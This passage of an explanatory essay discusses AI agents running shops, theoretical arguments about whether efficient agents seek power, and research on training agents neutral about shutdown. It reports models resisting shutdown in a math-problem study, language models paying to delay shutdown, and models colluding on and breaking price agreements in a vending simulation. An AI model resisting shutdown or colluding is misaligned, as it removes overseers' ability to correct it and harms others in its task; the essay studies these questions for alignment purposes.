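More capable models may even be less consistent across contexts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context of the five models that Trhlik and colleagues tested. Its exchange rates varied by a factor of 3.68 for the median pair, compared with 1.69 for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. A more capable model may be better at noticing what a task calls for, so its answers could become more consistent within each task but differ more between tasks. Five models are too few to establish this, but it would explain why the studies disagree.

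### AI shopkeepers

When an agent runs a shop, its choices cost money. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed the stock and set the prices at a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, helped with the project. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes the model's instructions, which told it to make a profit and said it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. In a later report, Anthropic said the shop lost money, partly because employees talked the model into selling goods, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss.

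Buying a cube and selling it for less is a losing cycle that comes close to a money pump against a working agent, with the customers as the traders. But it doesn't prove that the model had circular preferences. The model may have been giving up money to please its customers, which would make the discount a gift, like the cent that the pizza buyer in Rohin Shah's example loses to a friend. Or it may have lost track of what the cubes cost. In either case, the sales were wasteful by the standards of Anthropic, which wanted a profit.

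The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that newer models and better tools later made the shop profitable, though people could still manipulate it. A profitable shop can still have losing cycles of trades, since it can lose money on cubes and make it back on snacks.

Andon Labs also runs a simulated version. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes an agent that operates a vending machine for a year and haggles with suppliers, some of them dishonest. The main score averages five runs. When the test came out, Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, far more than the models of the time made. The shortfall roughly measures forgone gains, but much of it may reflect poor research or negotiation, and even an agent with perfectly consistent preferences could research or negotiate badly.

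In a version with competing vending machines, three newer models could email one another under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Breaking a price agreement is consistent behavior if it brings in more money. If all three sellers would have earned more by keeping the agreement, they wasted money as a group, although each may have been maximizing its own profit.

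Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had Claude agents bargain with each other over employees' belongings. Anthropic described the project as a pilot with a "self-selected participant pool" of its own staff (quoted in Digital Commerce 360, 2026). One agent, whose owner had told it to buy itself a gift for under $5, offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls. The offer suggests that the balls were worth at least $3 to the agent, but it doesn't give an exact price or show whether the agent would have sold them back for less.

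Shop records could provide a better test. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven real vending machines whose agents decide what to stock, what to charge and which suppliers to use. An agent that orders the same drinks every week at changing prices produces the kind of data economists collect from grocery shoppers. Researchers could check whether making the same purchases in a different order would have saved money, and whether the agent refused cheap offers and then paid more elsewhere.

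### Who pays for the mistakes

Agents that work for people mostly spend computing power, tokens, time and customers' money. In Vending-Bench 2, the agent pays for its tokens from its own balance. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports a charge of $100 per million output tokens and a typical run of 60 to 100 million, or $6,000 to $10,000. The agent therefore has to decide whether thinking longer about a supplier's offer is worth the cost. Outside such tests, the operator or the customer usually pays, and the agent may never see the bill.

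The agent may therefore have no reason of its own to correct an expensive inconsistency, but its operator does, at least for offers that come up often. Agents constantly deal with supplier quotes, discounts and decisions about how long to think, but hardly any agent has to trade American lives for Japanese ones. So the fitted exchange rates that look most alarming may be under the least commercial pressure to become consistent.

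Some evidence suggests that training can reduce inconsistency. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues in which rewarding a model for accurate forecasts also reduced the profit available from betting against it, although the researchers weren't aiming for consistency. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model to match chosen levels of risk tolerance, and its choices came close to the targets. Andrews proposes penalizing violations of the axioms during training, which needs no human labels because the model's own answers reveal the violations. He warns that a model could satisfy every axiom and still have terrible beliefs or goals.

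A rule against selling below cost would have stopped the losses on tungsten cubes, whatever the model's preferences were, and an operator may prefer such a simple fix.

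## What efficient use of resources implies about power, scope and time

An agent can divide its resources perfectly and still have no reason to get more. This matters because the last step in the argument for AI risk goes from "uses resources efficiently" to "seeks power."

Suppose an agent has 100 units of energy for the night and two greenhouses to heat. If it spends x units on the first and y on the second, it scores 16√x + 12√y points. One more unit adds about 8/√x points in the first greenhouse and 6/√y in the second. The best split makes these gains equal, as with the two programs that shared memory in Omohundro's talk. Here the first greenhouse gets 64 units and the second gets 36, and another unit would add about 1 point in either.

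The marginal value of a resource, usually written λ (lambda), is the gain from one more unit of it. When an agent allocates the resource efficiently, λ is the same in every use that gets some of it, and no higher in uses that get none.

This condition doesn't determine how large λ is. The agent gains from acquiring another unit only if λ outweighs the effort, delay, risk and anything else about getting it that the agent would rather avoid. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the case without these drawbacks, where extra options can't lower the best result an agent can reach, as long as the old options stay available and keep their value. But in practice, acquiring things can take time or provoke other people.

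### Three agents, one split

Imagine three agents that all heat the greenhouses with a 64/36 split:

- The one-night agent cares only about tonight's points.
- The easily satisfied agent wants the 179 or so points that 80 units can buy, and doesn't care about any beyond that.
- The long-run agent wants as many points as possible every night for ten years, and gets a new 100 units each night.

None of the agents could do better by its own standards, so none wastes anything. The easily satisfied agent could also leave 20 units unused. Someone who saw only tonight's split couldn't tell the agents apart.

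Now someone offers each agent a generator that supplies one extra unit every night, starting tonight. Each agent counts the trouble and risk of getting it as a loss of 5 points.

| Agent | Gain from the generator | Accepts? |
|---|---|---|
| One-night | About 1 point | No |
| Easily satisfied | None | No |
| Long-run | About 3,640 points over ten years | Yes |

The one-night agent would still take an extra unit tonight if it gave up less than a point to get it. Its deadline rules out only investments whose returns come after tonight. If the generator were free, the easily satisfied agent would have no reason either to take it or to refuse it.

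### How much a goal can absorb

As an agent gets more of a resource, it uses up its best options and λ falls. How fast it falls depends partly on the scope of the goal. Suppose Robert's hospital and a global health charity both fund everything that costs less than $500,000 per life saved. Another $1 million would save about two lives in either place. But the hospital might run out of useful projects after $20 million more, while the charity could spend billions and still save nearly two lives per million. Both spend efficiently and have equal reason to want the next million, but the charity has reason to seek much more money overall.

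A narrow goal can still absorb a lot of resources. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that even an agent that only wanted to calculate the digits of π would often have a reason to acquire unlimited physical resources. Such an agent would never finish, because there are always more digits to calculate. The hospital's administrator would be in a similar position if they wanted ever greater certainty that the power supply would never fail.

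### Tonight and tomorrow

Efficiency doesn't require patience either. With the best split, an agent earns 20√R points from R units of energy, and λ is 10/√R. Suppose the agent has 100 units tonight and will get 25 tomorrow, so λ is 1 tonight and 2 tomorrow. If it can store energy and cares equally about both nights, it should use 62.5 units each night, which raises its total from 300 points to about 316.

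If the agent can't store energy, or doesn't care about tomorrow, it wastes nothing by using all 100 units tonight. If the battery loses half of what goes in, a unit saved tonight becomes half a unit tomorrow, worth 1 point, so the agent gains nothing by saving it. The same is true if the battery is perfect but the agent cares half as much about tomorrow as about tonight.

λ is equal across two periods only when the agent can move the resource between them without loss and cares equally about both. Avoiding waste doesn't determine how far ahead an agent plans, which might be an evening or a century.

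### What most goals favor

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies mathematically whether we should expect an agent to want power even if we know nothing about its goal. In the paper's model, each state of the world has a reward, and the agent moves between states to collect as much reward as it can. To find out what most goals favor, the paper takes any assignment of rewards to states and considers every way of rearranging it.

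For example, suppose an agent cares about its average reward over an unlimited future and can settle permanently in any of 100 states, one of which is being shut down. If all the rewards are different, shutdown has the highest reward in 1% of the ways to rearrange them among the states, so the other 99% favor staying on. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that, in environments with certain symmetries, at least as many rearrangements favor keeping the larger set of options as favor keeping the smaller one.

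They define an agent's power in a state as how well it could do from there, averaged over possible reward functions and leaving out the reward of the state itself. If rewards are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2. A state that lets the agent choose between two permanent states has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two randomly drawn rewards.

More power in this sense isn't always worth seeking. In one of their examples, one route leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, but the first is best for only a third of reward functions.

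We also assume that the agent cares about the future. If it cares only about the next state's reward, and every state's reward has the same distribution, having more options later doesn't affect its choice. The strongest results are for agents that care about average reward over an unlimited future, which makes them even more patient than our long-run agent. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and say that their results don't prove that superintelligent machines will seek power.

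The same counting works for preferences that satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, because each set of such preferences corresponds to a utility function. Learning that an agent is coherent is some evidence that it prefers to stay on if the utilities are assigned to states of the world, but no evidence if they are assigned to whole histories of actions and observations. Suppose a record lists one of two commands, "off" or "on," at each of three steps, even though commands do nothing after the first "off." Of the eight possible records, four begin with "off" and four with "on," so rearranging their utilities favors neither. This is a statistical version of Shah's objection that any behavior fits some utility function over histories.

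### Whether power is worth its price

Gallow thinks Bostrom and others move too quickly from "power would be useful" to "the agent will pursue power." Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve many goals, but he doesn't try to become one, because he values the money less than the time it would take. In our terms, λ is positive but lower than the cost. Somebody might reply that a superintelligent machine could get rich at little cost. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply already assumes something about the machine's desires.

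He also considers an agent whose desires are random. In a one-off choice between two options with different expected consequences, it is equally likely to prefer either. When it faces a series of choices, he finds, as Turner and colleagues do, a bias toward options that allow more choices later. He also finds biases toward leaving less to chance and toward keeping its present desires, but no general bias toward gathering resources or staying alive. (*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.)

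Having more choices later can conflict with survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Roulette allows more choices later, so an agent whose desires are chosen at random will probably play.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that we don't need random desires to explain why an agent would resist shutdown. If a goal takes time to achieve, shutting the agent down before it finishes gets in the way, whatever the goal is. This is a good reply for any agent with unfinished work, including the one-night agent before morning, but it doesn't show how much the agent would sacrifice to avoid shutdown.

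Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a more general link between goals and power. He assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and that we have no reason to expect it to prefer one outcome to another, though he doubts the argument that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid losses. The agent's power depends on which probabilities it can give to the possible outcomes. If one path expands this range in every direction, an agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will almost certainly take it, and will accept some loss or risk to do so. He suggests that money, energy and computing power can expand the range in this way, though he admits that this is a considerable idealization.

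His result doesn't apply to the easily satisfied agent if it can already get its favorite outcome for certain, because no path can improve on that.

Tarsney also proves that we can't rank every pair of situations by power in a way that predicts what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One path lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. A second path lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves each of the others at 1/6. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the others equally should take the first path, which makes a good outcome certain instead of 5/6 likely. An agent that likes only one outcome should take the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance of that outcome instead of 1/3.

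But near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, would appeal to most maximizers. Tarsney makes exceptions for agents whose prospects are already very good and for cases where gaining that power would require a very large sacrifice. So a great deal depends on whether a future AI could realistically get that much power. He expects his results to be much less informative about machines in a world with many competing powers.

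### From some power to catastrophe

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes wanting power from pursuing it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne likewise point out that a state can seek power without trying to destroy all its rivals.

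Thorstad is also skeptical of counting rearranged goals. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If having more states made an option more attractive, most agents would go to Dreamland, and we could make AI agents safe by telling them about it. If instead a smart agent would see that these states are much the same, we can't learn much about shutdown from the number of states either.

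Thorstad adds that a rearranged goal may not be one the agent could easily have had. He gives helping an old lady across the street a value of 1 and robbing her a value of −100. Someone could swap the two numbers on paper, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become a robber. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but warn that rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find.

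Thorstad thinks language models understand instructions well enough to make extreme misreadings unlikely. For example, he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research, and it said no. The answer shows that the model understood the moral problem, but it's weak evidence about what an agent would do under pressure.

### Agents trained for long tasks

Developers might supply the missing assumptions themselves. Tarsney expects people to build increasingly agentic systems, because machines that can carry out complex plans could replace a lot of human labor. The agent that runs a simulated vending machine for a year is scored on its final bank balance. It can save January's money for June, and a higher balance always scores better. An agent trained on thousands of tasks like this might learn to build up reserves, keep its options open and avoid interruptions, since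 these habits help with most of them. Later theorems extend the counting argument to agents that aren't perfect maximizers, including some that settle for a good enough result, provided the process that selects their behavior could be directed toward many different goals.

There is some evidence that models resist interruptions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a study in which researchers gave thirteen models a list of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Instructing them to comply reduced this to 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4. When another team tested three models, explaining exactly how to comply eliminated the resistance.

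Thorstad points out that nothing catastrophic was at stake in these experiments. They do show that a model doesn't need an ambitious goal to resist shutdown, since an unfinished list of math problems can be enough.

Training also affects what an agent tries to avoid. The vending machine's operator could penalize the agent for lying to suppliers or for continuing to trade after the year ends. I expect an agent trained on long tasks to become more patient and to find more uses for resources, but what it is willing to do to get them depends on what else it learns.

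### Goals that run out

Designers can also try to keep λ low. Suppose an agent values success at 1 and failure at 0, and already has a 99% chance of success. Extra power can then be worth at most 0.01 to it. If seizing power had a 5% chance of ruining everything but otherwise guaranteed success, the agent would refuse, because a 95% chance of success is worse than 99%. If the risk were only half a percent, it would accept. Tarsney notes that agents that find most outcomes nearly ideal will particularly want power that protects them against the few bad ones.

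Risk aversion works differently. Suppose an agent has 100 units of a resource and can try for a million, but will be left with 1 if it fails. An agent that values every unit equally will try if its chance of success is above about 1 in 10,000. One that values resources by their logarithm will try only if the chance is above 1 in 3. The cautious agent still always wants more. Its caution helps only if doing nothing is safe, because it has a stronger reason to gamble if it expects to lose almost everything unless it acts.

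*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) mentions another proposal, which is to give an agent a utility function with a time limit, so that it prefers to shut down after a certain period. Like the one-night agent, it could still have a reason to resist an earlier shutdown.

### Neutrality about shutdown

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes using incomplete preferences to remove that reason. A trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. The agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley proves that this pattern and some other conditions together imply a rule he calls Neutrality+. When two options allow the same possible lengths, the agent adds up each option's expected utility given each length, without weighting by how likely that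 length is, and chooses the option with the higher total.

For example, suppose an agent will shut down after either one day or two, and can pay 1 point to make an early shutdown less likely:

| Option | Chance of early shutdown | Points if early | Points if late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 50% | 10 | 20 |
| Interfere with it | 10% | 9 | 19 |

An ordinary maximizer expects 15 points if it leaves the button alone and 18 if it interferes, so it interferes. An agent that follows Neutrality+ compares 10 + 20 = 30 with 9 + 19 = 28, so it leaves the button alone. It sees no value in giving up a point to delay shutdown, but it would still give up 1 point for a tool that added 2 points regardless of when shutdown came. The design therefore removes delaying shutdown as a reason to seek power but leaves other reasons in place.

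These preferences may also be more durable than the collector's inability to rank the egg and the album. The agent does not prefer one length to another, regardless of the number of points, and the guarantee in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* requires this kind of gap.

To train such agents, researchers run them repeatedly through the same small world and reduce the reward for choosing the same length too often. The reward on run i is

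d^(a − (i−1)/k) × c/m,

where d is a number between 0 and 1, a is how many times the agent has already chosen that length, and k is the number of lengths available. The last part, c/m, is the value of the coin it collects as a share of the most it could have collected in that time. Suppose d is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the longer one on its first two runs. On the third run, the multiplier is 0.9 for the longer length and about 1.11 for the shorter one. The agent can't remember its earlier runs, so it can't simply take turns, and it does best by choosing a length at random.

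Thornley et al. got this to work with simple agents in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, and Cullen and colleagues then tried it with more advanced ones. Cullen and colleagues scored usefulness by how much of the available reward an agent collected for the length it chose, and neutrality by how evenly it chose between lengths. On worlds they hadn't seen in training, agents trained by two standard methods scored about 0.75 on both measures. They were 11% and 18% more useful than agents trained with ordinary rewards. A language model scored 1.0 for usefulness and 0.96 for neutrality.

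Thorstad argues that solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance, and these usefulness scores can fail to reflect some of that loss. In one of the test worlds, an agent can collect a coin worth 2, or delay shutdown and collect one worth 4. A perfectly neutral and useful agent does each half the time and averages 3, while an ordinary agent always gets 4. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that total coins would be closer to the everyday meaning of usefulness, but an agent that maximized them would prefer longer trajectories, the preference they are trying to prevent.

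Cullen and colleagues also gave language models a chance to pay to influence when shutdown happened. They report that the training reduced the average probability of paying from 62% to 30% for a Qwen model and from 42% to 23% for a Llama model. For both models, paying was the most likely choice on more than half of the prompts before training and on 1% or fewer afterward. But an agent that fully followed Neutrality+ would never pay for a change in timing alone, so even the better of the two models was far from neutral.
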